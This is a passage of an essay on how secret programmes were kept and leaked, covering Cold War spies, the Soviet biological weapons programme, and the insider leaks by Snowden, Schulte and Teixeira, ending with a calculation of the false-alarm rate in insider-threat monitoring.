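That bargain kept the KH-11 satellite secret from American readers, but not from the Soviet Union. William Kampiles, a 23-year-old watch officer in the CIA's operations centre, took a copy of the satellite's manual in 1977 and resigned. Early the next year he sold it to a Soviet agent in Athens for $3,000. He had been one of the most junior of about 65 people in the centre, routing cables and reports for a salary of $11,523, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for workers with security clearances.

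The manual was much more valuable than that. Leslie Dirks, the CIA official responsible for it, testified that it was meant to explain the system to the people who used the photographs (Zimmer, 1978, *CIA Official Testifies at Spy Trial*). Officials told the press after the trial that Soviet analysts had mistaken the KH-11 for a satellite that took no pictures. For more than a year, Soviet forces had not hidden weapons when it passed overhead. The manual corrected the mistake, according to *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, a November 1978 newspaper report, and the Soviets apparently began to conceal some of what the satellite had photographed.

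Document control failed. The CIA had printed at least 350 copies, and estimates at trial of how many were missing ranged from 13 to 17. Nobody had noticed that Kampiles's copy was gone. He seems to have acted as much from boredom and a wish for adventure as for money. According to an encyclopedia entry, *William Kampiles*, he gave himself away by telling his former employers what he had done, expecting them to recruit him as a double agent. They had him prosecuted instead, and a jury convicted him.

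Christopher Boyce worked for TRW, a contractor in Redondo Beach, California, that built satellites for the CIA. He started in the unit that controlled the distribution of classified documents. From there he gained access to the company's most restricted communications room, known as the Black Vault, according to Crime Library's *Christopher Boyce & Andrew Daulton Lee*, a popular account. In 1975 he began selling satellite secrets to the KGB, with a childhood friend, Daulton Lee, as courier, and he spied for 21 months.

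Boyce gave political reasons. He said at his trial that he had discovered the CIA deceiving an ally and wanted the public to know. He claimed he had written a statement about it because Lee thought his own father could have the material released discreetly. Years later he told a television interviewer that he had thought he could "use the KGB to bash the CIA", as reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Baloney Salesman*. He might have counted as a whistleblower if he had stopped at the written statement, but selling secrets to a foreign intelligence service for almost two years is hard to reconcile with wanting to inform the public. Lee's motive was simpler. Boyce testified that Lee spent the Soviet money on heroin to smuggle into the United States.

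The vault protected documents from outsiders but did little to protect them from a clerk who worked there. According to *Boyce/Lee Case*, a press report in the CIA's files, Boyce testified that "security at TRW was a joke" and that employees regularly took alcohol into the vault. As a defendant, he had reasons to blame his employer, but TRW did fail to catch him. In January 1977, Mexican police arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy in Mexico City, which led to Boyce's capture. Boyce was sentenced to 40 years, which rose to 68 after he escaped from prison and robbed banks.

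In April 1985 he told a Senate subcommittee that spying had brought him "only depression" and servitude to a foreign bureaucracy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The senators were investigating whether clearances were too easy to get and keep. U.S. News & World Report's *Pentagon's Porous Security Shield* (1985) put the Pentagon's backlog at 280,000 applications, with 26,000 more arriving each month. That left investigators nearly eleven months behind, even before they reinvestigated anyone who already had a clearance.

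Thomas Cavanagh, a 40-year-old engineer at the aerospace company Northrop, had access to documents on the B-2 at its plant in Pico Rivera, near Los Angeles. He was in debt, and in 1984 he contacted the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and the embassy in Washington. The FBI intercepted his approaches, and that December he met three times with agents posing as KGB officers. At the second meeting he handed over manuals and blueprints that he had carried out of the plant under his coat, according to the FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004). He first asked for $25,000 and later for monthly payments of up to $30,000. A judge sentenced him to life in prison.

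The plant's exit checks failed, and ABC World News Tonight's *Engineer/Jennings* (1984) reported apparently serious violations of security procedures there. One control may have worked a little, since CR4's blog post *"On This Day" In Engineering History* recounts that Cavanagh refused to give up originals or make photocopies, which suggests that he expected someone to notice. But counterintelligence stopped him, because he had to find a buyer and the obvious places to look were Soviet missions that the FBI was watching. The spies at Los Alamos avoided this problem by using couriers.

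The cover story for the CIA's Project AZORIAN failed even though no employee was disloyal. The agency spent six years on the project, which aimed to raise the K-129, a Soviet submarine that sank in the Pacific in 1968. It said publicly that the recovery ship, the Glomar Explorer, was a deep-sea mining vessel owned by the billionaire Howard Hughes. In the summer of 1974 the ship raised part of the submarine while Soviet vessels watched from close by. Their crews did not realise what they were seeing, according to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*.

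Shortly after midnight on June 5, 1974, before the ship sailed, burglars tied up a guard at the Los Angeles office of Hughes's Summa Corporation. They took about $60,000 and some papers, then demanded $1 million for their silence, according to the magazine Coffee or Die. One of the stolen documents linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship. To get it back, the agency called in the FBI, which called in the Los Angeles police, and the search attracted attention. By autumn reporters had heard rumours.

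CIA director William Colby personally asked journalists not to publish. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, they held back until the *Los Angeles Times* ran a story on February 7, 1975. Seymour Hersh's exposé in the *New York Times* followed on March 19. The agency then had to cancel a planned second voyage to recover a section that had broken off. The weak point was a contractor's office that held a paper linking the cover to its sponsor. After the paper went missing, the agency could not respond without telling more people why it mattered.

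### Why most employees kept quiet

Steady employment is a plausible explanation for the silence in Danbury, where many of the engineers stayed for years and still met for coffee decades after the programme ended. John Charlton's case supports this explanation. Lockheed pushed him into early retirement in 1989, and he left with plans for a stealth ship and a naval mine. Nobody noticed until 1993, when he tried to sell the papers for $100,000 to an FBI agent posing as a French official, according to ClearanceJobs. But Boyce and Cavanagh both had jobs when they started, and the Manhattan Project did not tell most of its workers what the work was for, while replacing about a sixth of them every month. A secure job probably removes one motive for betrayal but does little about debts or political anger.

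Shared purpose clearly mattered to Berendsohn, who called HEXAGON a "massive contribution to national security", and others who worked on it have spoken with similar pride. But this evidence is skewed, because the former employees who attend reunions and talk to reporters are likely to be the ones who believed in the work. Boyce handled comparable secrets and concluded that the CIA was the problem. A new recruit can lose loyalty over facts that an older colleague accepts, and compartments make those facts harder to discuss.

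The **lack of an outside market** seems to have done more to prevent leaks. A satellite camera designer in 1975 could not take the design to a competitor and earn twice as much, as an AI researcher may be able to do with a training method. Aerospace companies did compete with one another, but for the same government customer. Anyone selling secrets therefore had to approach a foreign state, which most employees would never consider, and counterintelligence had only a small number of places to watch. The case of Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2, shows the limit of this explanation. He sold defence know-how to China many years after leaving Northrop. His most valuable asset was his expertise, which no exit search could have stopped him from taking. He received a 32-year sentence, and the Department of Justice said that he had created an international identity to hide the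 income.

Physical isolation was essential for the F-117, because anyone under its flight path could have photographed it in daylight. It does much less to explain how the satellites were kept secret. Perkin-Elmer built HEXAGON's cameras in a Connecticut town, and Northrop's and TRW's plants were in greater Los Angeles. A closed building was enough to hide hardware from people outside, but it did not stop Boyce, who worked inside the most restricted room.

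**Criminal penalties** weighed on honest employees. Berendsohn said that just speaking HEXAGON's name "could have landed me in prison". Such threats work well against gossip and memoirs, where the speaker gains little and is easy to identify, but poorly against someone who does not expect to be punished or who badly needs money. Kampiles thought the CIA would reward him rather than prosecute him, and Cavanagh risked life in prison to pay off his creditors.

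These explanations also rest on a biased sample. Historians can study a successful secret only after the government releases it, and the programmes still hidden may have stayed secret for other reasons. Its release does not prove that the secret was kept until then. No public case shows that a spy worked at Perkin-Elmer's Danbury plant, but Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos also remained unknown to the public for more than half a century.

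## The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike the secret American bomb, satellite and aircraft programmes, the Soviet biological weapons programme broke a treaty. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed the verification clauses from a British draft. When the Soviet government ratified it in 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons, but it was greatly expanding a programme that dated from 1928 and continued into 1992. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote the main history of the programme, gives this outline in slides published by the University of Maryland (2013).

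### Weapons research in a pharmaceutical organisation

Biologists did much to bring about the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued around 1970 that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov probably saw military money as the quickest way to revive it. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which would develop weapons under the guise of civilian biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) dates its founding to 1973 and 1974.

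Biopreparat did some civilian work, though Davis, a former British defence intelligence specialist, writes that this never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. That work was enough to explain a plant's large fermenters and trained microbiologists, since a vaccine factory needs them too.

Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ widely, partly because they cover different groups of people. Davis thinks the whole system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, across 52 sites that included workshops, garages and cover operations. He adds about 15,000 at the Defence Ministry's own biological facilities. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* gives only "several thousand scientists and technicians" developing potential weapons. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens at 1,000 to 2,000. Of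 the tens of thousands of people who worked for the organisation, probably no more than a few thousand could have told an outsider much about the weapons.

The Soviet Union had a public health network of more than 100 facilities that monitored plague and other dangerous diseases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2006), in *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period*, found that only a small number of these facilities and their staff worked directly on the biological weapons programme. But the network was centralised, so the military could use discoveries from all of it.

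### What employees were allowed to believe

Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends. The open legend, meant for local people and others, was that the institute did civilian research. The closed legend was that it also developed defences against biological attack. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance, according to Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides.

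The closed legend, which held that the work was defensive, was useful because defensive research also requires dangerous germs, so seeing them did not prove the story false. Probably fewer employees believed it than the clearance figures suggest. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. The legend still gave employees who saw through it something to tell their families and a reason not to ask questions.

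Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend briefings at which KGB officers said the United States was developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union must do the same. When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, the party newspaper *Pravda* reported this but did not print the articles containing the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Biopreparat scientists have since claimed that nobody told them about the treaty, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

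American counterintelligence may have made the briefings more believable. From the mid-1960s until 1971, the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American biological weapons. After President Nixon ended the US programme in 1969, they added hints that it continued in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". But its effect is uncertain, because Leitenberg found no mention of the American claims in the available Politburo papers and none of his informants had heard of the operation.

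Officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons, because its existence was illegal. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and Central Committee papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems". Two KGB departments in each institute controlled its records and all its communications. Senior staff also had false identities. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of Biopreparat's former deputy head Ken Alibek, recounts that he was an army colonel but never wore his uniform. He carried two internal passports, one of which identified him as a civilian.

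The state also restricted scientists' publications and travel. Institutes withheld the results of classified vaccine research from journals but published other work on the same diseases. Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and had a generous budget for Western equipment, but he had never been allowed to travel abroad before 1989, according to the encyclopedia article *Vladimir Pasechnik*.

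Inside the programme, people talked more freely than the rules allowed. Alibek learned more from colleagues during a cigarette break than from a month of memos, and military scientists told Biopreparat staff about plans the staff were not cleared to know. In the United States, such gossip across compartments might have reached a reporter, but Soviet scientists had no free press to approach and could not easily leave the country, so it did not expose the programme.

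### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, in April and May 1979. It killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, which describes a later investigation based on Russian health records and interviews with survivors. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The city also had a military microbiology institute belonging to the Defence Ministry rather than to Biopreparat.

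News reached the West slowly and in exaggerated form. The National Security Archive cites press reports from early 1980 of an explosion at a secret military installation and about a thousand deaths. American intelligence analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring of 1979 and found signs that might support the story. Around March 1980, an interagency committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department's declassified *Intelligence Assessment* includes the department's dissent. The department agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them.

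This distinction mattered because old stocks could have predated the treaty. Keeping them would still have been a violation, since members had to destroy what they had, but it would not have proved that the programme was growing. Anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, so the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak was plausible to anyone without access to the victims. Intestinal anthrax would have supported that explanation, while pulmonary anthrax would have pointed to airborne spores, but the Soviet authorities controlled the medical evidence. Satellite images could show a guarded building or unusual activity around it, but not whether the fermenters inside contained a vaccine or a weapon.

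Western governments also made little effort to find the programme. Davis writes that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets for biological weapons. In 1979 a senior British official still described the threat as "nebulous". The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that the accusations were damaging the treaty. The Reagan administration weakened its case by accusing the Soviet Union of using fungal toxin weapons, which Leitenberg says the Soviets never produced.

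Soviet officials maintained for years that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. This explanation was the subject of a public meeting at the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1988, and further meetings were planned at Johns Hopkins and Harvard, according to Einsel's memorandum *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988). Independent scientists disproved it only after they gained access to the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) established that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have caused human and animal cases along that line.

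### Pasechnik's defection

In October 1989 Pasechnik defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He later told British officials that thinking about the work had kept him from sleeping. His motive was closer to a whistleblower's than a paid spy's, but a Soviet scientist had no obvious lawful way to expose a programme whose sponsors included the country's leaders.

Analysts had earlier suspected one building in Sverdlovsk. As an institute director, he knew what his own laboratory was for and how it fitted into a network of supposedly civilian sites. He could also describe current research, including attempts to create new germs by genetic engineering. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the effort he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. His account gave inspectors specific places to visit and claims to check. Even so, Davis writes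 that technical experts took until 1991 to persuade their own governments of the programme's importance.

Soviet leaders expected Pasechnik to talk and argued about how much to admit. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published their internal papers. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft that suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict earlier denials. The ministry withdrew the wording within a week, and two Central Committee staff members complained that the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, had "no right to disclose" such information even to the draft's recipients.

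On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors formally protested in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a report on the programme. Hoffman considers the report very selective. Leitenberg believes that only Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and the head of the KGB knew everything, but if Zaikov was misleading Gorbachev, then Gorbachev may not have known everything either. Alibek helped to deliver the official reply to the protest. Karpov told him that he knew what Alibek did, and that "none of what is written here is true".

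The two Western governments did not tell the public either. They wanted to settle the matter quietly and to avoid weakening Gorbachev, who was dealing with German reunification and a collapsing economy. The Spectator (January 1993) claimed to be the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he arrived.

### The inspections and Alibek's account

A joint British and American team made the first visit to Biopreparat sites in January 1991, also in secret. The Soviet authorities had had time to prepare. The Politburo had begun to discuss destroying its biological stockpiles and bomb-filling machines in November 1986, during negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty that was likely to bring foreign inspectors. Much of the destruction took place between 1989 and 1991, while research continued. The hosts still lied about what the visitors saw, according to Leitenberg,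 and the team left more suspicious than before. Without Pasechnik's information, the team might have found the visit reassuring.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and ordered an end to the offensive programme. That autumn Kanatjan Alibekov, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief since 1988, left for the United States and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He had run more of the programme than Pasechnik had, and his account and further visits largely removed doubt about its scale.

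Some of Alibek's claims are much weaker than others. In *Biohazard*, he describes a meeting in 1988 at which officers told him of a decision to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with anthrax and other agents. Leitenberg rejects this, saying that the Soviet Union started work on such a system in the 1970s but never completed it, and that Alibek did not mention it when American officials debriefed him. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Wellerstein (2012) reports a talk at which Leitenberg said more generally that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Alibek's account of Biopreparat's purpose and organisation is more reliable, because Pasechnik and other former employees described the same system.

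### How long the secrecy lasted, and what ended it

The Soviet Union cheated on the treaty for 18 years, by Leitenberg's count, before the British and Americans confronted it with detailed evidence. Foreign newspapers had carried rumours since the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but the public got no confirmation until 1992. A state that controls movement and the press can therefore hide a programme employing tens of thousands of people for well over a decade without public confirmation. The programme could stay hidden even if some employees guessed the truth, as long as they had no safe way to publish it.

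The same secrecy misled people who were supposed to supervise the programme, and only a tiny circle knew enough to ask what it was for. Biopreparat spent enormous sums on production capacity, but Leitenberg could not establish whom the military planned to attack or how it would have delivered the germs. He suspects that the programme ran out of control.

This secrecy depended on keeping senior people from leaving. A technician who escaped could have described a building or one experiment, but Pasechnik could explain the system. Compartments offered little protection against his leaving because he needed that knowledge to run an institute. China's recent limits on foreign travel by some AI researchers are a similar control. But the Soviet evidence comes mainly from two men who left while the state was weakening, so it is hard to separate the effect of their departure from that of Gorbachev's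 reforms and the Soviet collapse.

Even the finding about duration comes from a single closed society, before the internet and widely available commercial satellite images. A covert AI project would face many more outside observers, and its rivals might not have closed their intelligence desks.

The military side of the programme offers some further evidence that defectors matter. Zilinskas noted in 2005 that public testimony had covered only the nominally civilian part, and that the Defence Ministry had run the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. The military programme's main sites are still closed to outsiders. Russian officials again deny that an offensive programme ever existed, and Russia has made disclosing information about it a crime.

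## Mass copying at the NSA, the CIA and the Air National Guard

The Northrop engineer Thomas Cavanagh carried stealth bomber blueprints out of his plant under his coat, which limited how much he could take. By the 2010s, US intelligence agencies kept most of their secrets as files on shared networks, where one person could copy more in a few months than Cavanagh could have smuggled out in years. A Defense Intelligence Agency official told Congress that the documents Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would make a stack more than three miles high if printed.

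Networks also weakened need-to-know. Systems administrators often need access to every file on a system to maintain it, even if they have no work reason to read any of them. Snowden, Joshua Schulte at the CIA and Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard all had technical jobs that gave them access to far more than they needed to know.

### Edward Snowden at NSA Hawaii

Snowden joined the CIA in 2006 as an entry-level computer support officer. From 2009 he worked mainly at NSA sites as a contractor, and in March 2012 Dell moved him to one in Hawaii as a systems administrator. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the result of a two-year inquiry, dates his first mass copying to July 12, 2012. He eventually removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and from a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. The committee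 found that none of his methods required advanced computer skills. In March 2013 he took a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents.

Snowden's employers had missed several warnings. A CIA supervisor held six counselling sessions with him in about six months over his behaviour at work. The CIA later added an entry to his record in the database that agencies use to check clearances, but the NSA had checked the record three weeks earlier and received no alert about the new entry. The entry's content is redacted in the declassified text, but it was serious enough for the CIA to refuse him access in 2010, when Dell tried to place him there. The company that reinvestigated him in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

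In Hawaii, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden was storing far more data than most employees and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. His copying did not trigger the NSA's automatic alerts for abnormal network traffic, because his job involved moving large numbers of files.

In May 2013, after copying documents for about ten months, Snowden told his supervisor that he needed medical leave and flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3 and reported him to the NSA on June 5, the same day *The Guardian* published the first article based on his documents. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act later that month, but he went to Russia, which gave him asylum and later citizenship, and he has never stood trial.

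### The dispute over Snowden's motives and the harm he did

Snowden says he acted to expose surveillance that violated people's privacy. The House Intelligence Committee, which adopted its review unanimously, called him "a disgruntled employee". The committee's best evidence is the timing of the mass copying, which he began less than three weeks after an NSA official reprimanded him for an angry email. Snowden has said that his "breaking point" was misleading testimony to Congress by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, but Clapper testified eight months after the copying began.

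Other parts of the committee's case are weaker. Its staff did not interview Snowden, and they learned his colleagues' views from officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The committee wrote that no co-worker recalled him raising concerns about the legality or morality of US intelligence work, but it also mentioned a colleague from an earlier posting who remembered him saying the government had overreached on surveillance. The Intercept (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the committee's conclusions, and an essay at Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's summary one-sided and "contemptuous of fact".

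Nobody has fully measured the harm from Snowden's copying. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents and, by June 2016, had identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight concerned its own capabilities and would put American troops at greater risk if Russia or China had the files. The intelligence agencies examined only a small subset of the documents and did not plan to assess the rest. By August 2016, the press had published or cited less than 0.1% of the full collection. The House Intelligence Committee said that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since his arrival in Moscow. He insists that he has not shared the full collection with anyone.

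The case for a public benefit rests mainly on a few of those published documents. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Snowden had revealed, was unlawful. Congress ended the programme in its existing form the next month. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the congressional intelligence committees had failed to understand or represent public concern about surveillance, and that reform would have been unnecessary if they had. This also weakens the House committee's argument that Snowden should have taken his complaint to Congress, since the committees he would have complained to already knew about the telephone programme. The law did let contractors complain to Congress, but the House committee conceded that the 1998 statute did not explicitly forbid reprisals and relied on a Defense Department regulation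 for that protection.

Snowden's disclosure of the telephone programme was whistleblowing in the broad sense, although he did not qualify as a whistleblower under the law. The rest of what he took is much harder to defend. The committee found that the vast majority of the documents had nothing to do with programmes affecting individual privacy, and he could have started the same debate with far fewer of them.

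### Harold Martin's collection

Three years after Snowden fled, the FBI found that another Booz Allen contractor had been taking secrets home since the 1990s. Harold Martin had worked for at least seven companies at several agencies, including the NSA, with clearances up to Top Secret and access to compartmented information. Agents who searched his Maryland house in August 2016 found boxes of paper and, according to prosecutors, about 50 terabytes of digital data. That figure covers everything on his devices, much of which may not have been classified.

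Martin's lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving anything to anyone, and the public record shows neither a leak nor espionage. Investigators may have found him partly by luck. Two weeks before the search, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun to publish NSA hacking tools, and investigators were looking for the source. Prosecutors never charged Martin with supplying the tools.

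Martin kept his clearance for about two decades, so several reinvestigations must have missed the collection. Background checks look at debts, arrests and foreign contacts, and would not normally reveal documents kept in a garden shed. In March 2019 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's unmonitored network

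The CIA learned that a collection of its hacking tools had been stolen on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained them and called the collection Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had taken the data in the spring of 2016. The network kept too few records of what its users did, so the task force could only estimate the amount taken as between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text.

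The data came from the development network of the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that builds hacking tools. The task force found that the network's users shared administrator passwords and had indefinite access to old data. Nobody monitored their activity. The centre had not put most of its sensitive tools into compartments, and it had not prepared for the tools to leak. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

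The network had nevertheless complied with every CIA requirement in force. The agency had secured its main office network early but let the teams running specialised systems decide how to police themselves, on the grounds that they needed speed and particular functions. The task force added that if a foreign state had received the data and not revealed it, the CIA might still not have known of the loss. The same would have been true of most data on the agency's specialised systems.

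Tighter access may have helped keep the final versions of the tools from leaking. The centre stored them in a folder called Gold, which it had protected better than the rest of the network. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because the site had published older versions of the tools when newer ones would have been easier to exploit. Gold was also several terabytes in size, which made it harder to remove, so access controls may be only part of the explanation.

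Schulte had worked at the centre as a software developer. Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024) reports that he abused administrative privileges to take the material. The Justice Department said his motive was revenge, and NBC Miami quotes the chief prosecutor saying that Schulte resented the CIA's response to his earlier security breaches. His managers therefore had reason to watch him before the theft. The task force found that the agency's medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices had sometimes failed to combine what each knew about an employee.

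Schulte denied the leak. In March 2020 a jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in July 2022. A third jury convicted him in September 2023 of possessing child sexual abuse images. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for all his crimes. Prosecutors had asked for life, according to *Ex-CIA Coder Who Sent Secrets To WikiLeaks Gets 40 Years* (Brush, 2024).

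### Jack Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

Teixeira took far less than the others but still caused a diplomatic crisis. He was a junior airman whose job maintaining computer networks for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts gave him access to Top Secret files from many agencies. In 2022 he started sharing their contents with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images. They dealt mostly with the war in Ukraine, and Task & Purpose reports that some strained US relations with South Korea and Israel.

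Prosecutors did not claim that Teixeira wanted money or worked for a foreign state. He seems to have wanted to impress his online friends. The posts spread to other sites, and officials identified him only after the press reported on them in April 2023, more than a year after he began posting. The FBI arrested him that month, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty to all six charges in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

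Superiors told Teixeira twice in the autumn of 2022 to stop taking notes on intelligence or searching for it, and early in 2023 another superior saw him reading material unrelated to his job. The Air Force Inspector General found that members of the unit had failed to act properly on this behaviour, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Inspector General found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the disclosures, but The Washington Times wrote that the supervisors had known he was posting.

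The inspector general concluded that some members had deliberately withheld the full details because they feared security officials would overreact. Proper reporting would have shortened the disclosures by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The inspector general also criticised briefings in which the unit gave computer support staff classified intelligence to help them understand the mission. After these briefings, a colleague who saw Teixeira reading intelligence could not be sure he was breaking a rule.

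The Air National Guard punished 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Guard also relieved the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. The punishments could make supervisors elsewhere report warnings sooner, but could also give them a reason to keep quiet about warnings they have already missed.

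### What Executive Order 13587 was meant to do

President Obama had tried to prevent this kind of leak before any of these cases became public. In 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. In response, Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011. The White House's *Structural Reforms to Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011) describes a tension between agencies' need to share classified information immediately with authorised users around the world and their need to keep it secure.

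The order required every agency with classified networks to set up an **insider-threat programme**, which combines records that different offices normally keep separately, such as security violations, disciplinary complaints and computer logs. An analyst can then connect a manager's report of a bad-tempered employee with a network engineer's report that the same employee's drive is unusually full, and may have a reason to ask questions that neither report would raise alone. The order also created a national task force to help agencies and set minimum standards. According to the text reprinted in beSpacific's *Executive Order*, each agency kept the main responsibility.

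User activity monitoring software records what each account opens, searches for, copies or prints, and alerts an analyst when this breaks a rule or departs from the person's usual pattern. It works best when people's jobs are narrow enough to make that pattern clear. An administrator's routine file transfers between servers can hide theft, as Snowden's did. Even when the software raises no alert, investigators can use its logs to establish what someone took, which the CIA could not do in 2017.

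Under **continuous vetting**, automated record checks alert investigators, who decide whether a clearance should stand. After Snowden, the House committee also told the intelligence agencies to share adverse information automatically and to update their common clearance database as close to real time as possible. These changes would have fixed the failure to share his CIA record, but they would have helped less with Teixeira. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by late 2021, but his supervisors' warnings were not in any police or credit file.

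A **two-person rule** requires a second authorised person to approve certain actions by administrators, such as copying classified files to removable media. The House committee directed the NSA to adopt such a rule for its most privileged administrators. The rule can fail because colleagues tend to trust one another. Several of Snowden's co-workers gave him their security credentials when he asked, and one lost a clearance over it. The rule would also fail if the second person approved every request without reading it.

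**Tighter access to shared stores** reduces what any account can reach. The CIA task force recommended separating hacking tools, and the people who know about them, into physically and digitally distinct areas. As with older compartments, developers lose some of the easy collaboration that the centre had kept its network open to allow.

### Why the order did not stop the leaks

Snowden began his mass copying nine months after Obama signed the order, Schulte did so four and a half years after, and Teixeira more than ten. Martin was already hoarding documents when it took effect and continued for almost five years. The order did not prevent these leaks, but the dates do not show that its remedies were in use.

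The NSA mostly lacked basic controls against insider threats when Snowden was copying files. The government issued its minimum standards for insider-threat programmes in November 2012, four months after he had started. After he fled, the NSA drew up a list of improvements called "Secure the Net", but many were unfinished in July 2014, including fairly simple ones such as two-stage controls for administrators. On August 29, 2016, two days after the search of Martin's home, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully installed the technology to oversee them. The House Intelligence Committee believed that a few simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The committee had the benefit of hindsight, but two of those measures, two-person controls on transfers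 and disabling removable media for staff who did not need it, would have constrained him however normal his activity looked.

The CIA already had monitoring but did not extend it to the network that needed it most. Its task force attributed the delay on specialised systems to choices about resources and to cultural resistance. This part of the task force's report became public only because prosecutors used it as evidence against Schulte, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office. In 2020 Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that Congress was wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity rules that bind other federal departments. He also claimed that few improvements had followed the report, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures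 led to massive 2017 breach*. Much of the evidence for or against that claim is classified.

Teixeira's case is stronger evidence against the remedies themselves. By 2022 agencies had had a decade to set up their insider-threat programmes, and people in his unit had seen the behaviour that such a programme should catch, but the information never reached those who could have acted on it. Better software might have detected him sooner, but the unit's main failure was that people did not file the reports that an insider-threat programme is meant to combine.

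### The false-alarm problem

Even a fully applied monitoring system has a statistical problem, because very few employees are leakers or spies. Suppose an agency has 100,000 staff, 10 of whom are bad actors, and uses a test that flags 99 percent of bad actors and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The test would flag about 10 bad actors and about 1,000 innocent employees.

The test catches 9.9 of the 10 bad actors on average, or nearly all of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,990 honest employees, which is about 1,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is therefore

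9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0098, or just under 1 percent.

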